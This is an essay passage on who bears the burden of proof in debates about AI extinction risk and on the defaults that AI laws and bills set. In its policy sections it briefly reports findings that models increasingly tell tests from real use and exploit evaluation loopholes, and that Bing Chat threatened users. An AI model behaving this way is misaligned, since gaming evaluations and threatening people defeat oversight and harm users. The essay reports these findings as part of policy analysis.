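
1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the chance of destroying humanity is one in 10,000 each year, the chance over a century is about 1%. Neither system is guaranteed to be safe, but only one is likely to destroy humanity within the century. Yampolskiy adds that nobody gets a second chance after an extinction. This makes a failure much worse, but it doesn't establish how often failures would happen.

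A lack of proof that a model is safe can be evidence of danger if somebody has looked hard for the proof. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a demanding safety test would pass 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. If the model fails, the likelihood ratio is 70% to 10%, or 7, and her credence that it is dangerous rises to about 44%. If the company never ran the test, it is also true that nobody has shown the model to be safe, but Ruth has no result to learn from, so her credence should normally stay at 10%.

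Often, though, people who say that a product's safety is unproven only want to keep it off the market. As with Tim's ladder, they can argue for that without showing that the product is dangerous. They would make their point more clearly by saying "we don't know that this model is safe enough to release" than by saying "this model is dangerous".

### "The proposed measure is unjustified, so the risk is not real"

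Richards and colleagues nearly state this argument in full. If superintelligent AI is a plausible threat to humanity, they ask, why not stop all AI research, bomb data centers and outlaw the chips that AI runs on? They suspect that most AI researchers would reject these measures, and conclude that researchers recognize "at some level" that extinction is "a distant likelihood".

The conclusion follows only if anyone who took the risk seriously would want to bomb data centers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could still have many reasons not to. They may think that bombing would start a war, kill innocent people or merely move the research elsewhere.

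Many researchers apparently see a serious risk from AI, but that doesn't mean they support a ban. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no ties to a company. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Only 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, a far milder measure than a ban.

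Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also treats whether AI is dangerous and what to do about it as separate questions. paddo reports that he agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed, and that he published a plan to keep building AI. Critics may think the plan is reckless, but the plan doesn't show that Amodei secretly thinks AI is safe.

People's behavior can be evidence of what they believe. If a mechanic said that a plane had a 10% chance of crashing and then boarded it with his children, the other passengers would doubt that he meant it. The mechanic could avoid the danger completely by staying on the ground, but an AI researcher who resigns is still exposed to whatever other researchers build. Staying in the job is therefore weaker evidence of what the researcher believes.

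A person's refusal of a cheap and effective measure is more revealing. Even a very small risk would justify such a measure, so someone who understands it and still turns it down probably thinks the risk is negligible. However, this only shows what that person believes, and they could be wrong.

Richards and colleagues also point out that AI depends on people for its energy and chips, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep humanity alive. This is evidence about the danger itself, and people can assess it without discussing anyone's policies.

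#### Arguments from motive

After Coxon resigned, some people attacked the warning because of the laws it might help pass. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that the researcher Parker Thayer saw the start of a well-funded publicity campaign to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Thayer found that accounts of people who worry about extinction had spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes, and he connected them to funders who had also invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk agreed that somebody had been preparing a "psy op" for a long time.

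Motives matter when people rely on someone's word. If Coxon would have posted the same warning whether or not AI was dangerous, his post is no evidence of danger. Readers should then go back to whatever they thought before they read it, but his motives give them no reason to think AI is any safer.

Musk doesn't seem to think the risk is imaginary. According to Axios, he has put it as high as 20%. A campaign can be manipulative and still be about a real danger, just as a company selling burglar alarms may exaggerate the threat in a neighborhood with many burglaries.

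Alexander replies that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried as those with ties, and that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are a sales trick. It restores some weight to the experts' opinions, but people still have to decide how much weight they deserve.

Ball makes the related objection that journalists have asked too little about where claims of extinction come from, because they assume that the people who make AI must know best. He says the real counterargument is about how the industry has framed the issue, not about the probabilities. His complaint about journalists is reasonable, since knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on the future of humanity. But a better framing would not by itself make extinction less likely, and his article's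 title says that AI won't kill us.

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell gave both an epistemic and a practical reason in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She called the claim that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely, because she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She also said that focusing on existential threats drew attention away from more important things. Someone could accept either reason and reject the other. Swoboda and colleagues also question her point about attention, noting that more investment in AI could help people deal with both present and future harms.

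### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues' study suggests that pointing out the confusion between the two burdens often wouldn't bring people who argue about AI much closer together, which is evidence that the confusion isn't the main reason they argue.

The study covers what guests said about AI risk in episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third combined their work. The models also added unstated premises that an argument needed to make sense. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments. They found nothing invented, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

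About 76% of the 1,943 conclusions the process produced rested on an argument with at least one unstated premise, so leaving out a premise is normal and doesn't show that an argument is bad. Guests left out value premises most often (42.5%), followed by definitions.

The models compared different guests' optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction, looking for claims that could not both be true. They picked out the *root* disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

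| Type of premise | Left unstated, all topics | Share of premises about extinction | Share of root disagreements about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 32.3% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 4.9% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual: what is true now | 9.1% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value: what is desirable | 42.5% | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, a far larger share than they made up of the premises. People seldom disagreed about values, though they often left their values unstated. The adversarial collaboration between skeptics and worriers had also pointed to different expectations about the world.

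Yampolskiy and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, for example, interviewed separately, both treat extinction as unacceptable but make different forecasts. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and thinks personal AI assistants will block manipulative AIs much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks countermeasures that work against ordinary mistakes are no help after a fatal one. Explaining the burden of proof to them would not by itself change either forecast.

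The same is true of a public quarrel between Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker. In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". Alexander (2026) agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that such debates were bad for finding the truth, but said he had never proposed one for that purpose.

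In his debate with Alexander about intelligence, Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will eventually be more intelligent than people. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical piece in Rand's voice, points out that both men think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it without banning it. If so, they agree more about policy than about AI itself.

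The podcast study's interviews tend to focus on science and technology, so a similar study of congressional hearings might find more disagreement about what to do. The study also has no category for claims about who has to prove what, so if a guest treated safety as the default, the models might have recorded this as a value or a definition, or missed it.

People may also agree on values less than they seem to. Two people who both call extinction unacceptable may disagree about how much money or freedom to give up for a slightly lower chance of it, and the interviewer wouldn't find this out without asking.

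One result suggests that guests felt an uneven dialectical burden. Pessimistic conclusions about AI had an average of 5.85 supporting premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. The difference is small, and it doesn't show who had the better evidence.

### Questions that show which burden someone means

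Ruth and Colin can't settle a disagreement about how AI will behave by sorting out their burdens of proof. But they can find out whether that is what they disagree about. These questions would help:

- **"If you were convinced that the chance of catastrophe was 10%, would you support the measure?"** If Colin says no, his objection is to the measure, and Ruth won't change his mind with more evidence of danger. She should ask what he thinks it would cost or why he thinks it would fail.
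- **"Would you still oppose the measure if it cost nothing?"** If Colin would accept it, he was objecting to the price. If he would still refuse, he may think the risk is negligible or that the measure would backfire.
- **"Which harm do you mean, by when, and with what precautions?"** Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports LeCun's view in two words that could mean several things. On the podcast, he called catastrophic risks manageable through gradual development and countermeasures. If his lack of concern assumes that people will take such precautions, it is no reason to skip them.
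- **"Is that a reason to expect the harm, or a reason to guard against it?"** Ruth might say that a mistake could kill everyone. That is a reason to guard against the harm, and she would need something else to show that it is likely.
- **"What should happen while neither of us can prove our case?"** If Colin says that the company should carry on, he is making a recommendation and has a practical burden to meet. If he says only that people should keep an open mind, he is talking about belief and hasn't yet said what the company should do.

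## Which default should govern AI policy

So far Ruth and Colin have argued about one company's plan. A law has to cover many companies and many models, and tests on some of those models will be inconclusive. Lawmakers therefore have to choose a default for models that nobody has shown to be either dangerous or safe.

Suppose Ruth and Colin agree that 2 of the next 100 models will be dangerous. Testers examine all 100, with these invented results:

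| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show danger | 1 | 0 |
| Tests are inconclusive | 1 | 38 |
| Tests show safety | 0 | 60 |

A permissive law would let developers release any model that nobody had shown to be dangerous, so one dangerous model would reach the public. A strict law would let them release only models that testers had shown to be safe, which would stop the dangerous model but also keep 38 safe ones off the market. The strict law is better if releasing a dangerous model is more than 38 times as bad as withholding a safe one. Ruth and Colin could accept every number in the table and still disagree about how the two harms compare.

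They could also disagree about rights. Colin may think a government has no right to stop a developer without evidence against that developer's model, while Ruth may think a company has no right to expose people to a risk they never accepted. Neither would want the strict law if they agreed that no model was dangerous, but they could agree on an estimate of 2% and still have both disagreements.

Better tests would make the choice of default matter less. If testers could clear 30 of the 38 safe models with unclear results, the strict law would hold back only eight safe models. The strict law also gives developers more reason to resolve an unclear result, because they can't sell the model until they do. Under the permissive law, an unclear result is as good for a developer as a clean one.

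### Those who would restrict AI must justify it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that liberty should be the default in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society much as earlier technologies did, and they think a government should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A licensing requirement for developers would have to meet this test, but public funding for defenses against AI attacks would not, because it doesn't stop anyone from building anything.

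Policies that make AI less available also deprive people of benefits, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can reliably measure that loss. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they give the example of encryption, which the US government once feared would help criminals hide their messages. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring back doors, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. If its developers had been required to prove it harmless before releasing it, it might still be unavailable, because criminals do use it.

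Narayanan and Kapoor add that limiting who can have powerful AI may increase the danger. If many applications rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every application that uses that model, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would rather build *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

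Ruth could apply Narayanan and Kapoor's test to their own position. The belief that a powerful model is safe enough to release is also controversial, and reasonable people who might be harmed by it can reject it. If the state does nothing, it leaves those people to live with a risk that somebody else chose. Resilience also assumes that enough of society survives to recover, which is reasonable for a computer worm but not for extinction. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but that the more important question is whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology.

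They answer that catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI does enormous harm by pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, is a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They also argue that organizations will test an AI on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory.

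The asteroid example doesn't help their case much. Until the new measurements came in, 2% was a sensible estimate, and it would have been reasonable to start planning a deflection. The robot example is better, but it works only if dangerous systems misbehave while the stakes are still low. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use better AI to detect it. They may be right, but this is a prediction about research that developers still have to do.

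The journalist Derek Thompson objected that even AI's developers don't know what risks will emerge, which in his view justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied by asking where such action would stop, and whether Thompson would ban models that anyone can download, require approval for every release, or restrict where researchers may travel. They expect a government that cannot name a limit to keep asking for more power. The demand for a limit is fair, and Ruth could meet it by proposing a law that covered only the most capable models and expired after a few years.

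### Developers must show safety first

People who would put the burden on developers usually give three reasons:

- **A mistake may be irreversible.** People can end a delay, but they cannot undo an extinction.
- **The people at risk did not consent.** *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by someone who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, argues that without a global consensus "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't". Tim's handyman could refuse to climb the ladder. Someone who has never used AI cannot refuse the risk of a catastrophe.
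- **Developers have better evidence.** They run the tests and keep the records, and Bengio and colleagues note that they have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

These reasons support different rules. The risk of irreversible harm favors requiring approval before release. The public's lack of consent favors asking the public, which even a perfect safety test would not do. Companies' better access to evidence favors requiring disclosure, since a company can hand over its test results whether or not anyone has the authority to stop its model.

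The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, draws on all three. Its early signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the former national security advisor Susan Rice. Under the statement's default, nobody may develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and the public strongly supports it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense".

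As Russell describes it, the statement's prohibition would end only when its opponents had met a burden of proof, which could take two years or never happen. A six-month pause, by contrast, would end after six months whatever anyone had learned. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how much risk would still count as safe.

Polling could provide evidence of public support for a prohibition on superintelligence. In a US poll by the Future of Life Institute, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the current unregulated course. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but he seems to have counted everyone who didn't choose the status quo, which could include people with no opinion. The 64% who said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement are a better measure of support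 for the prohibition.

The statement's proposed prohibition also does not cover ordinary AI. The Future of Life Institute wants developers to build controllable tools for health, energy and other specific problems. A person could therefore support the prohibition and still think developers should be free to release a better medical chatbot unless someone shows it is dangerous.

For models below superintelligence, many groups ask for less than a prohibition. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organizations asked the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. A week later, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. This admission makes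 it hard for the companies to claim that nobody has raised a doubt worth answering, though it doesn't prove the danger.

Colin could object that developers couldn't meet the burden however safe their models were. People use a general-purpose model for so many things that no set of tests can cover them all. Bengio and colleagues describe an *evaluation gap*, meaning that a model's test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. If no available test can show that a model is safe, requiring developers to show safety first would prevent them from ever releasing one. The Statement on Superintelligence faces a harder version of this problem, because scientists would have to agree about a kind of system that nobody has studied.

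Defenders can reply that developers could show safety without proving it beyond all doubt. Regulators approve medicines that have known side effects, and airlines fly planes whose engines could fail. Scientists could also learn about controlling superintelligence from theory and from less capable systems. If that evidence still left most scientists unconvinced, Ruth would say the prohibition was working as intended.

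This reply is more convincing for superintelligence than for next year's chatbot. Delaying an ordinary model would deprive people of benefits they can already see, and its developer could usually correct a mistake. Before recommending a prohibition, Ruth would still have to explain how to enforce it in countries that reject it.

### The first duty is to produce evidence

AI develops quickly, but evidence about its risks takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a press release in which a United Nations panel described only the risk of waiting, that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too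 late to act. Someone who hears only about that risk could mistake it for an argument to act on any warning.

Even a careful assessment goes out of date quickly. The one Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026 used evidence from before December 2025, so it could not cover the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, suggest easing the dilemma by requiring developers to produce evidence now. They distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from *process regulation*, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that not knowing enough about AI can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation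 immediately.

They list 15 goals for such regulation. These include protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers to register their most advanced models, commission independent risk assessments, document how to shut a system down, and report serious incidents. They judge that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government institute to study AI risks.

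#### Why waiting may not bring the evidence

Casper and colleagues think the evidence that reaches policymakers is biased. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the choices that had led to them, so other developers could not learn from those choices. Some harms are also harder to study than others, such as the subtle associations that affect how a chatbot describes people, which are harder to catch than openly racist statements. And a long record of success can hide the risk of a rare disaster, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

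Companies can also exploit uncertainty. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three unattributed quotations are about AI. The first is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action against tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The second is from Fred Singer, who in 1990 called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024.

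The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't show that the opponents of SB 1047 were wrong. By 1965 the US surgeon general had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The doctor wrongly dismissed strong evidence, and people can ask for evidence without doing that. Casper and colleagues also chose cases where the warnings proved right. A fair comparison would include false alarms and overreactions, such as the restrictions on encryption.

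Some defenders of evidence-based policy ask for less than the tobacco comparison suggests. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 coauthors argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of risks before pursuing "highly committal policy". They also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that this proposal gives regulators no particular role in either. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, demands more and would keep the existing rules until people understand AI's *marginal* risks, meaning those it adds to the risks of existing computer systems. But outsiders may be unable to measure these risks without new disclosure rules.

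Casper and colleagues also criticize five of Bommasani's coauthors for leaving out their ties to AI companies. Readers should know about such ties, but they aren't evidence that the argument is wrong. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI to see whether companies dominate the evidence that reaches regulators this way. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of the same length, while those from governments, universities and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against one way companies might capture regulators, but it doesn't show what companies leave out or how they influence research before anyone cites it, which is what worries Casper and colleagues most.

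#### California's compromise

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he said that California's approach had to be "based on empirical evidence and science" and asked a group of scholars for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) answered that policymakers should use simulations, comparisons with other industries, and tests in which experts try to make a system fail, not only evidence of harms that have already happened.

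The scholars called their approach "trust but verify". They recommended that developers publish information about their systems, and that governments protect whistleblowers, support outside evaluation and collect reports of harm. Bommasani had helped write the 2024 defense of evidence-based policy, so defenders and critics of evidence-based policy disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend disclosure requirements and whistleblower protections, because these would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

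Colin might worry that such rules will lead to tougher ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. They also say the burden on companies would be light, since the leading developers have already promised to do much of the work. The burden is light if a developer only has to fill in a form after release, but a process rule that makes it wait for an audit before release can delay a model as effectively as a ban.

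A duty to produce evidence also doesn't determine what to do when the evidence is unclear. In the example with 100 models, better tests might clear most of the safe ones, but lawmakers would still need a rule for the rest. The studies that Ruth and Colin considered earlier have the same limit, because even a useful study may be inconclusive when a decision is due.

### The burden should rise with a measure's cost and irreversibility

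Lawmakers could ask for more evidence when a measure would cost more or be harder to undo, instead of choosing one default for everything. Ruth would then need only a plausible concern to justify incident reports, but a strong case to justify a worldwide halt. The action thresholds for monitoring, testing and a halt differed for the same reason. Bommasani's standard for highly committal policy fits this idea, as does Kapoor and Narayanan's view that governments need stronger justification for more extraordinary interventions.

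Developers' decisions can also be harmful and irreversible. A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so by the same principle it should need better evidence of safety before publishing them than before offering the model on its own website.

This position can explain why each of the first two seems right in some cases. People think first of liberty when a government wants to close a laboratory because of a rumor, and of safety when a company wants to release something it could never take back. The position is less helpful when both choices are irreversible. If Belrose is right that enforcing a global pause could lead to tyranny, Ruth and Colin have to compare that danger with the danger of going ahead.

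In practice, anyone can describe their own proposal as modest. Ruth may call a two-year halt temporary, while Colin calls it the end of an industry. A government might also move in small steps from registration to audits to licenses, or a developer from one slightly more capable model to the next, without ever having to justify the whole change. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early policy choices can shape what is possible for a long time, so a rule may be harder to repeal than it looks.

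Lawmakers can reduce this problem by agreeing on categories before anyone has a particular model to defend. For example, they could require disclosure from every developer that spends more than a certain amount on a model, require audits above a higher amount, and require approval only if tests find that a model has a specified dangerous ability. Spending and computing power are poor measures of danger. Casper and colleagues argue that this matters little if a mistake only causes unnecessary paperwork, but that bans need much more careful analysis. Bommasani and colleagues add that officials should be able to change both the thresholds and what they measure.

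Because restrictions can build up in small steps, lawmakers could review them all together every few years, much as OpenAI considered the improvements in several models together before it released ChatGPT agent. They could also give a costly measure an expiry date, so that its supporters have to justify it again.

Of the four positions, this one best reflects how the evidence a decision needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Its main weakness is that people disagree about how bad each mistake would be. One person may care more about a developer's lost freedom and another about a stranger's exposure to risk, and they have no common scale for comparing the two.

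### What current laws and bills require

The first US state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, mostly require disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53 already requires developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they manage severe risks. New York's law will apply to large developers with annual revenue of over $500 million, which could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

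*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of them law, that would give the federal government more power over AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Law or bill | Status on December 4, 2026 | What a covered developer must do | What could stop a release |
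|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Disclose its safety framework and report incidents within 15 days | No approval needed |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Disclose its safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No approval needed |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Make similar disclosures and, from 2028, undergo a yearly independent audit | No approval needed |
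| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Not passed | Undergo evaluation by an independent organization | The government finds the model dangerous and blocks it |
| MONITOR Act (federal) | Not passed | Undergo independent evaluation and obtain approval before release | The government doesn't approve the model |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft | Let government evaluators test models inside the company, and meet government standards | The model fails the standards, or the government finds it unacceptably dangerous |

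The state laws put the burden of producing evidence on developers, but let them release a model without first convincing an official that it is safe. They are closest to the position of Casper and colleagues. The MONITOR Act would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards, the government would have to justify stopping a model. The SAFE AI Act would place burdens on both developers and the government, since developers would have to meet standards and the government could still block a model it considered too dangerous.

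The strength of a power to block dangerous models depends on the standard of proof. If officials needed only a reasonable suspicion, they could stop almost any model whose tests were unclear, and the FRONTIER Act would work much like a licensing law. If they had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, they could rarely use the power, and even a model with a 10% chance of causing one could be sold. A comparison of the bills therefore needs to cover how much evidence a block requires as well as who must provide it.

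The SAFE AI Act also covers some decisions before release. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and officials could require limits on how quickly a company's systems gain new abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. They point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. AI is advancing so quickly that lawmakers might have to revise some of the delayed measures before they took effect.

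#### How the federal proposals changed

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger draft. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page proposal that would have set aside state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, they and four colleagues from both parties introduced the draft's rules for frontier models as a separate bill (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

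Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Neither the revised bill nor the other two would override stronger state laws. That matters for the burden of proof because a weak federal law that overrode Illinois's would remove a duty to undergo audits, even if Congress passed it in the name of safety.

Bills can also move the burden of proof toward the government without appearing to. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticizes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers and that leaked in October. He thinks the bill would arguably make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

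Any of these proposals may take a long time to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The same week, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on its own AI proposals, which included Bernie Sanders's call to ban superintelligence.

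#### What the government already does without a new law

Officials can change the default in practice without changing the law. President Trump signed an executive order in 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of what they could do in cyberattacks.

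Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize this approach. A developer might prefer a statute because it can specify what evidence officials need and how long they may take, while an informal request leaves both to the officials. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of restrictions that bypass ordinary lawmaking, so they would also have a reason to prefer a written rule, even if they opposed what it required.

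### What a default leaves unsettled

Whichever law Congress passes, its choice will not be evidence of how dangerous AI is. In the example at the start, one of the 39 models with inconclusive tests was dangerous, so each had about a 2.6% chance of being dangerous. The strict law would block all 39 and the permissive law would release them, but each model's chance of being dangerous would be the same under either law.

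If the MONITOR Act passed and officials turned down a model because its developer had submitted too little evidence, they would have found only that the developer had not met its burden of proof, though a headline might say they had found the model dangerous. Similarly, when a company releases a model in California after publishing a safety framework, that does not mean the state has checked the model and found it safe.

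A law can still lower the probability of harm by changing what people do. If mandatory tests lead developers to find and fix a fault, their models become safer. But if developers ignored the law, the models would be as dangerous as before.

In their letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners wrote that it "should now be clear" that the most advanced systems pose substantial catastrophic risks. A senator could doubt this and still vote for the audits the groups wanted, in order to find out, or could agree and vote against the audits because the auditors might be incompetent or leak a company's secrets.
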